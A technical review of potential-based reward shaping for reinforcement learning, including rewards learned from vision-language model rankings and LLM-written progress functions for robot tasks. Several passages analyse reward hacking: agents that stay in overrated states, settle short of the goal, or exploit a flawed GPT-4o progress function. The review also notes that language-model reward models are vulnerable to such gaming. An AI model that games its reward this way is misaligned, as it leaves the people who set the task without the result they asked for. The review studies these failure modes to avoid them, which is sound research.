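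With the terminal penalty, an agent that falls into lava receives −0.45 instead of 0, so it learns to avoid the lava after one fall. But it also receives −0.45 when time runs out, whatever state it is in, and this penalty looks random if the state description does not include the time. The terminal penalty also lowers the reward for the first success from 1 to 0.55.

This matters less once the agent's estimates have fallen by 0.45, or if the task rewards are much larger than the potential. If the agent uses a table of Q-values, the designer can cancel a flat potential completely by starting the estimates at −0.45. Subtracting 0.45 from the potential of every non-terminal state would have the same effect while the potential is flat. But once the network has learned to tell states apart, the worst ones would have negative potentials, and the agent would get a reward for failing from them.

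### Leaving the discount out of the shaping term

Dropping γ from the shaping term removes the penalties for small improvements. Jeon, Heim and colleagues did this in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, where they trained a simulated humanoid robot to run. They found that the discounted term could make learning unstable, and that training was faster and more stable without γ. They acknowledge that dropping γ gives up policy invariance.

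The change adds (1 − γ)Φ(s') to the reward at every step. Over an endless episode, these additions sum to no more than the highest potential. The distortion is small in the humanoid task, because matching the commanded speeds gives a reward of up to 15 per step, while the potentials total at most 6 at their standard weights.

Omitting γ from the shaping term can cause a large error in a task with a single reward of 1. Suppose the annotator has overrated a state, giving it a potential of 0.9, and the goal is 50 steps away through states with a potential of 0.1. Without γ, the agent gets −0.8 immediately for leaving the state and later a discounted 0.9 × 0.99⁴⁹, or 0.55, for reaching the goal. The total is −0.25, while staying forever gives 0, so the agent should stay. With γ restored, leaving is better than staying by 0.61, as in the original task.

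Jeon and colleagues also varied the weight of each shaping reward from 0.1 to 10 times its standard value. Performance changed far less when the functions served as potentials than when they served directly as extra rewards.

### How much experience a good potential can save

The savings depend on how the learning algorithm uses the potential. Dai and Walter (2019), in *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process*, found a strict limit for one family of algorithms. They studied tasks where the agent maximises its average reward per step. For each pair of states, they calculate how much reward the agent expects to miss, compared with the maximum possible, while travelling from one to the other by the best route. The largest of these amounts is their measure of the task's difficulty.

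Shaping can lower the cost of going from s to s', but it raises the cost of the return trip by the same amount. In Dai and Walter's two-state example, the trips cost 2.2 and 2.0, and the best potential can only even them out at 2.1. If the cost in one direction is close to zero, shaping can nearly halve the maximum cost. Dai and Walter prove that shaping can never reduce the maximum by more than half, provided it is finite and the best average reward is below the highest possible reward. For the UCRL2 algorithm, the bound on the experience needed grows with the square of the maximum cost, so a perfect potential reduces that bound to about a quarter at best.

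UCRL2 already explores systematically. An agent that relies on random actions has much more to gain from shaping, because it may need exponentially long to find the goal by chance. Dai and Walter caution that shaping could matter more for other algorithms or for discounted rewards.

The savings can also be larger if the algorithm uses the potential to rule out parts of the task. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that starts in the middle of a maze with the goal on the right. A good estimate of the optimal values lets the agent ignore the left half. The paper's algorithm assumes that, for some factor β, V∗ is at most β times the given estimate in every state. It caps the agent's own value estimates at β times the given one and uses smaller exploration bonuses where the given estimate is low. The leading term of the paper's bound then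 depends only on the states that the estimate could not rule out. This is not potential-based shaping, since the estimate never enters the reward as a difference. The method also depends on the constant that rankings leave open. β can be adjusted to offset a change of scale, but adding the same number to every estimate makes good and bad states harder to tell apart.

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, use a potential to shorten the time over which the agent has to plan. A potential equal to V∗ makes planning ahead unnecessary, but a standard algorithm doesn't exploit this, because it still tries to estimate long-term returns with the original discount factor. Their method, HuRL, lowers the discount factor to λγ, with λ between 0 and 1, and changes the reward to

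R + (1 − λ)γΦ(s')

The potential substitutes for the distant rewards that the agent now ignores. With γ = 0.99, the agent effectively looks about 100 steps ahead, and λ = 0.95 reduces this to about 17. During training, λ can rise towards 1, which gradually restores the original task.

HuRL does not have the guarantee of policy invariance while λ is below 1. If the potential is within ε of V∗ in every state, after adding whatever constant fits best, the resulting loss in return is at most

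ε(1 − λγ)² / (1 − γ)²

At γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, this is about 35ε, so an error of 0.01 in the potential could lower performance by up to 0.35. Adding a constant to the potential makes no difference here, which suits potentials learned from rankings. Cheng and colleagues conclude that only the relative ordering of states matters, but their bound also depends on the sizes of the gaps, which rankings provide only indirectly.

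In Cheng and colleagues' robot simulations, ordinary potential-based shaping made a standard algorithm called SAC perform worse than with the original reward, while HuRL learned faster with the same potentials. They attribute the poor results to two effects of shaping. It changed the scale of the rewards, to which SAC is sensitive, and it did not shorten SAC's planning horizon.

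## How well does a learned potential work when added to a task reward?

In Cheng and colleagues' robot simulations, potential-based shaping made the SAC algorithm perform worse. Müller and Kudenko also used SAC, and their method, VLM-PBRS, fits the potential to pairwise rankings. Their agents did better with the shaping term than without it on seven simulated robot tasks, though only slightly on two. They describe VLM-PBRS as the first method to learn a potential from a vision-language model's preferences.

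### The training loop

After 10,000 steps of unguided exploration, VLM-PBRS labels 20 random pairs of camera images every 4,000 steps, refits the score network and recomputes the shaping rewards stored in the replay buffer. The potential changes about 250 times over a million steps. SAC trains on random batches from the buffer, which holds the last 200,000 transitions, so without the recomputation it would train on a mix of rewards from 50 versions of the potential.

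Only the vision-language model and the score network use the camera images. The agent's policy takes in a list of numbers that describe the positions of the robot and the objects. For each new task, a person writes one sentence, such as "Open a drawer."

VLM-PBRS adapts RL-VLM-F, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024 for tasks with no reward of their own. RL-VLM-F fits scores to a vision-language model's choices in the same way, but it uses the score directly as the reward. It also makes two queries per pair, one to compare the images and one to turn the comparison into a label, whereas VLM-PBRS makes one query to a small model. Müller and Kudenko chose the smallest versions of Ovis2 (16 billion parameters) and Qwen3-VL (8 billion) that reliably answered in the required form. Either model fits on one 40 GB graphics card.

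### Seven tasks and four rewards

Four of the tasks come from Meta-World, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm: opening a door, a window and a drawer, and pressing a button. The other three take place in Franka Kitchen, where the arm has to open a microwave, flip a light switch or turn the knob for a burner, with many irrelevant objects in view. Müller and Kudenko compared four rewards:

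- **Sparse:** 1 for every step on which the object is in its goal position, and 0 otherwise.
- **Dense:** a hand-written reward for moving the gripper to the object and the object to its goal.
- **RL-VLM-F plus sparse:** the learned score as a direct reward, added to the sparse reward.
- **VLM-PBRS:** the shaping term, added to the sparse reward.

They trained five agents for each combination of task and reward and measured the discounted return on the sparse reward alone. This return is higher when an agent succeeds sooner, so it is more informative than the success rate.

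With the sparse reward alone, agents that reached the goal by chance soon learned the task, but many never reached it and had a return of zero throughout training. VLM-PBRS improved on this baseline in every task. All its agents learned to press the button and open the window within about 200,000 steps, and on the button task it outperformed the dense reward. In the kitchen, its agents learned more slowly and less reliably.

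Adding RL-VLM-F to the sparse reward worked about as well as VLM-PBRS on the window and microwave tasks, but it interfered with learning on the button, burner and light switch tasks. On the drawer and door tasks, its returns fell below those of the sparse reward alone, while those of VLM-PBRS did not. The comparison tested both methods only with labels from small models and the same single-query prompt, so it doesn't show how well RL-VLM-F works with the larger models and two-stage queries of its original design.

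Five runs per method is a small sample when each run either finds the goal or does not. If every run has an even chance of success, two identical methods will differ by two or more successes about a third of the time. Chance could therefore plausibly explain the small gains on the drawer and the door, but it is a less plausible explanation for the button and window results, where every VLM-PBRS run succeeded.

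### Why the same scores can help in one form and hurt in the other

Suppose an episode lasts 500 steps, γ is 0.99, and the learned scores lie between 0 and 1. The gripper is resting against the front of the drawer, a state that the annotator overrates, with a score of 0.9. Opening the drawer takes 50 steps through states with a score of 0.2, and the open drawer has a score of only 0.1. VLM-PBRS multiplies these scores by 0.9 and sets the final potential to zero. The discounted returns are:

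| Reward | Stay at the front | Open the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse alone | 0 | 59.8 |
| Sparse plus the score | 89.4 | 73.7 |
| Sparse plus the shaping term | −0.8 | 59.0 |

If the score is added directly to the task reward, the agent receives 0.9 on every step it spends at the front of the drawer, so its optimal policy is to stay there. If the score is used in a shaping term instead, the same mistake lowers both returns by 0.8, so the difference between them doesn't change.

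The table also suggests that a bad potential does the most harm before the first success, when the shaping term is the agent's only signal and can lead it away from the drawer. After the agent has opened the drawer, it can also learn from a task reward worth dozens of points, while the potential can never exceed 0.9.

Motif, which Klissarov and colleagues presented in 2024, also added preference-based rewards to an uninformative task reward. According to Müller and Kudenko, Motif fitted the added rewards to a language model's preferences between text descriptions of states. These rewards were not potential-based, so they could change which policy was best.

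It is less certain that RL-VLM-F failed in these experiments because its added reward changed the optimal policy. An agent can also get stuck because the added rewards are large or noisy, even if the optimal policy is unchanged. Telling these causes apart would require checking whether the failing agents earned more total reward than an agent that completes the task.

The guarantee doesn't explain the success of VLM-PBRS either, because it doesn't cover how quickly an agent learns. Müller and Kudenko write that inaccurate labels only reduce the gain in learning speed and do not risk a worse policy, but slower learning does mean a worse policy if training stops early. They acknowledge that inaccurate labels could make learning slower than with the sparse reward, and that frequent changes to the potential may hinder convergence.

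### Label accuracy and the gains

To measure accuracy, Müller and Kudenko compared the models' answers with the true positions in the simulator. The better image was the one with the object closer to its goal or, if the object was equally close in both, the one with the gripper closer to the object. Always choosing the first image would give 49.5% accuracy.

| Task | Model | Label accuracy | VLM-PBRS compared with the sparse reward |
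|---|---|---|---|
| Open the microwave | Qwen3-VL | 75.3% | Better, but slow and less reliable |
| Turn the burner knob | Qwen3-VL | 70.2% | Better, but slow and less reliable |
| Flip the light switch | Qwen3-VL | 60.4% | Better, but slow and less reliable |
| Press the button | Ovis2 | 59.4% | Much better, and ahead of the dense reward |
| Open the window | Ovis2 | 54.7% | Much better |
| Open the door | Ovis2 | 48.5% | Slightly better |
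| Open the drawer | Ovis2 | 47.7% | Slightly better |

Within Meta-World, the two tasks with above-chance labels had the large gains. Across all seven tasks, label accuracy predicts learning speed poorly, because the kitchen had the best labels and some of the slowest learning. Müller and Kudenko attribute the slow learning to the kitchen's larger state and action spaces, which make it harder to explore. The kitchen prompt told the model to judge by the object first and the gripper second, the same rule that defined the correct answers. The Meta-World prompt gave no such rule, so the difference in prompts explains part of the accuracy gap between the two models.

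Learning was fast on the window task even though Ovis2's judgements there were only 54.7% accurate. Most of its errors came from a bias toward the second image, which partly averages out because the order is random. The judgements that did not depend on the order were at least 90% correct.

The same reasoning makes the small gains on the drawer and the door harder to explain. Müller and Kudenko suggest a few well-labelled examples may have helped, or the shaping term may have encouraged exploration generally. But on these two tasks, the judgements that did not depend on the order were wrong more often than right, which counts against the first explanation. Müller and Kudenko suspect the bright green drawer and the solid black door with its odd handle looked unlike anything in the model's training data.

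All these accuracies were measured on images from expert policies, which reached the goal within 50 steps. Early in training, an unskilled agent produces mostly images in which the object has not moved, so the model has to compare them by small differences in the gripper's position. Accuracy may be quite different on these images, which are the ones that matter before the agent first succeeds.

A designer without access to the true positions needs another way to spot bad labels. Müller and Kudenko propose counting "no preference" answers, which they found were rarer when accuracy was higher. Ovis2 fits this pattern, giving none on the button and the window, 26 on the door and 98 on the drawer. Qwen3-VL is a partial exception, since it gave fewer on the burner (563) than on the microwave (613) even though it was less accurate on the burner.

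### What happens when the labels are wrong on purpose

For a more controlled test, Müller and Kudenko replaced the vision-language model on the door task with a program that took the correct answers and flipped a fixed share at random. They trained 20 agents for each level of accuracy. Higher accuracy generally led to faster learning, with a clear improvement from 60% upwards. Below 50%, the potential pointed away from the goal more often than towards it, and the agents learned more slowly at first than with the sparse reward.

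Even with every label wrong, the agents eventually overtook those with only the sparse reward. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the shaping term made exploration more efficient even though it pointed the wrong way.

The mathematics of shaping, together with SAC's exploration bonus, explains how the agents could recover from a bad start, but not how they got ahead. Until the agent first succeeds, every policy it has tried has a task return of zero, so the true shaped value of every action in a state is −Φ(s). Once the agent's estimates match these values, no action looks better than any other, and the potential no longer steers the agent away from the goal. SAC also rewards the agent for varying its actions, so it goes back to exploring.

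Better exploration is one possible reason. The potential starts near 0.45 in every state. In simple algorithms, this is equivalent to optimistic starting estimates, which encourage the agent to try new actions. Each refit also changes the potential slightly and may send the agent to different places.

Another possible reason, unrelated to shaping, is the size of the buffer. It held 200,000 transitions for VLM-PBRS and RL-VLM-F but 1,000,000 for the sparse and dense rewards, a difference that Müller and Kudenko do not discuss. Suppose an agent first succeeds after 600,000 steps and collects 100 rewarded transitions. The larger buffer would then hold 600,000 transitions, and about one in twelve training batches of 512 would include a rewarded one. The smaller buffer would hold 200,000, and about one in four batches would include one. The smaller buffer could therefore help an agent learn from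 its first success, although it also discards that success sooner.

Two more baselines, a sparse-reward agent with the smaller buffer and an agent with a constant potential, would help to separate these explanations. Without them, it is unclear how much of the advantage over the sparse reward, both in this test and in the main experiment, is due to the rankings. The comparisons between accuracy levels avoid this problem because those agents all used the same buffer size, so they are the best evidence that better rankings make a more useful potential. But the flipped labels were independent errors, which a network can average out, so the 60% threshold may not apply to a model that repeats its mistakes.

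### More labels or a different loss

Only batches of 5 pairs (about 1,200 labels per run) did clearly worse. Batches of 10 (about 2,500 labels per run) did about as well as larger ones. Earlier work had found the mean absolute error more robust to noisy labels than the cross-entropy loss, but it had no clear advantage here. Müller and Kudenko suggest that it didn't help because Ovis2's errors come mainly from its preference for the second image, not from arbitrary mistakes.

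### When a language model writes the potential

A language model can also write the potential as a program, without any rankings. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o a description of a simulated robot and its task. In one response, GPT-4o divided the task into stages such as "move to object" and "grasp object", and wrote code that determines the current stage and calculates overall progress. The agent's reward is a bonus for success plus a shaping term that uses this progress as the potential. The agent also receives a numerical encoding of the current stage's name.

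In tests on the robot simulators Meta-World and ManiSkill, this method beat two other methods based on language models on nearly every task. It almost always succeeded on two hard tasks, picking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, while the other methods succeeded less than 15% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues ran a test that provides the evidence missing for RL-VLM-F. They used the progress function directly as the reward, with everything else apparently unchanged. The success rate rose and then fell while the total reward per episode kept rising, which is reward hacking. Learning was stable when they used the same function as a potential. They do not say whether the direct version kept the success bonus. If it did not, losing the bonus may explain some of the difference.

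The paper prints one of GPT-4o's progress functions, for picking up an object and moving it to a goal. The code contains several mistakes, which become visible when one works out its values:

| Situation | Progress according to the code |
|---|---|
| The gripper approaches an untouched object from more than 30 cm away | 0, regardless of the distance |
| The gripper is 25 cm above an object that is still on the table | 1.5 |
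| The object is 1 cm from its starting point, lifted, and 20 cm from the goal | −17 |
| The lifted object is 24 cm from its starting point and 12 cm from the goal | 2.5 |
| The object is at the goal | 1.0 |

If this function were the reward, the agent would earn 2.5 per step for holding the object short of the goal but only 1.0, plus any bonus, for finishing. An agent might first learn to finish and then learn to stop short, which would match the rise and fall in the success rate, though the paper does not say which of its results this function produced. Used as a potential, the function leaves the optimal policy unchanged if the usual conditions hold, but it is still a poor guide because lifting the object by 1 cm gives an immediate shaping reward of about −18.

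This approach needs the exact positions of the objects, which a simulator provides but a real robot usually lacks. *Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by tracking points on the objects in camera images. A language model writes the structure of the potential, and an optimisation procedure fits its numerical settings to five demonstrations.

Xu and colleagues also object to potential-based shaping itself. If a robot lifts an object and drops it at the last moment, the shaping terms cancel, and the return is almost the same as if it had never touched the object. They argue that this makes it hard to learn from partial successes, and they add milestones that preserve credit for progress the robot later loses. But the same cancellation stops a robot from profiting by repeatedly lifting and dropping the object. An agent that learns from single steps can still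 learn from the shaping rewards, because it gains reward for the lift and loses it for the drop.

### When the task reward is also learned

Shaping is guaranteed not to change which policies are optimal under the task reward, so the guarantee is only as useful as that reward. In Robo-Dopamine, Tan and colleagues use a vision-language model's estimate of progress as the potential. On real robots, they also use this estimate to decide when the task is complete, giving the agent a reward of 1 whenever it reaches 0.95. If the model gives a half-inserted plug 0.95, then inserting it halfway counts as success, and shaping doesn't correct the mistake. In a separate test, the model correctly judged the outcome of 167 out of 180 attempts.

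Even so, the form of the reward mattered a great deal on three real tasks, where the success rate was 85.0% with the full method and 41.3% without policy-invariant shaping. Tan and colleagues report that agents without this shaping reached a "good-enough" state and stayed there. In simulation, the final success rates were nearly the same with shaping (81.0%) and with the sparse reward alone (79.9%), but agents needed 395 attempts to reach 80% of the final rate with shaping, compared with 560 without it. This would be expected if shaping changes how quickly an agent learns but not what it should learn.

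How a method handles shaping at the end of an episode can also weaken the guarantee. *AtomicRL* (2026), a method for long robot tasks, adds a progress-based shaping term to a sparse reward but sets that term to zero on the last step, including when time runs out. Grześ had proposed this rule and later corrected it because it leaves the potential of the second-to-last state in the sum.

Researchers have also used shaping to train language models. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds a learned shaping function to a reward model trained on preferences. Policy invariance would then preserve the behaviour that the reward model scores highest, even where those scores are wrong. *SHAPE* (2026) assigns potentials to stages of a language model's reasoning, and argues that learned step-by-step reward models need expensive labels and are vulnerable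 to reward hacking. Its discount factor depends on length, whereas the standard theorem assumes a fixed one.

### Comparing moments within one attempt

Many robotics methods now fit scores to comparisons. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, lists some that use human judgements, some that use AI judgements, and one, Rank2Reward, that applies the Bradley–Terry model to the order of video frames. Frame order provides rankings without any labelling, since later frames in a successful demonstration usually show more progress. But these rankings are wrong when the robot stalls or drops something, which happens often during training.

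Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, correct this by comparing moments within a single attempt. If a robot drops a cup and picks it up again, the moments after the drop should score lower than both the moment before it and the moment of recovery. GPT-5.6 Sol and human annotators independently marked such events in recordings of real robots. On one set of 8,146 recordings, they agreed on the main type of event 88% of the time.

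The comparisons enter training through a penalty in place of the Bradley–Terry loss. Let p be the score after the drop, q the lower of the scores before the drop and after the recovery, and m a required margin. The penalty is

(p − q + m)² if p > q − m, and 0 otherwise

With q = 0.55 and m = 0.1, the score after the drop has to be 0.45 or lower. If it is 0.50, the penalty is (0.50 − 0.45)² = 0.0025. The size of the gap therefore depends on the margin m, which the designers set, rather than on how consistently an annotator answers. The score is also trained on successful recordings, with a target that rises from 0 to 1 over the course of each recording. The program then uses the trained score as the potential, sets the potential to zero at terminal states, and adds the resulting shaping term to the task reward.

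In a controlled test, Nie and colleagues varied the training signal and trained agents on four simulated tasks, with five runs each. The last column gives the average success rate over training.

| Training signal | Comparisons satisfied in new recordings | Average range of scores within a recording | Success during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 41.6% | 0.593 | 19.6% |
| Comparisons only | 58.9% | 0.002 | Lower than with time and comparisons |
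| Time and comparisons | 54.5% | 0.510 | 36.7% |
| Time and preferences between whole attempts | not reported | not reported | 19.4% |

The model trained only on comparisons satisfied the most comparisons but produced an almost flat potential. Its shaping term, built from differences of at most 0.002, is negligible beside a task reward of 1. The potential was probably flat because some comparisons require scores to stay level during a stall, and a constant score satisfies those perfectly. Time labels solved this by spreading the scores from 0 to 1.

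Adding preferences between whole attempts did not help, which fits the theoretical result that such preferences contain little information about a potential. Comparisons within an attempt nearly doubled the success rate, even though the resulting model got only slightly more than half of such comparisons right in new recordings.

The full method had an average success rate of 62.5% on 40 tasks from LIBERO, compared with 44.4% for the sparse reward. LIBERO is a collection of simulated robot tasks in four groups. On two of these groups, Robo-Dopamine and a third learned reward model, Robometer, did no better than the sparse reward, so a learned reward does not always help. The three models also had different training data, and Robo-Dopamine received only one demonstration per task, so the differences between their results do not isolate the effect of the comparisons.

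Nie and colleagues also trained real robots for 30 minutes per run. On three precise insertion tasks, the success rate was 60.0% with their potential and 23.3% with the sparse reward. On three easier tasks, the rates were 90.0% and 66.7%. Each result comes from three training runs per task, with 20 test attempts per run.
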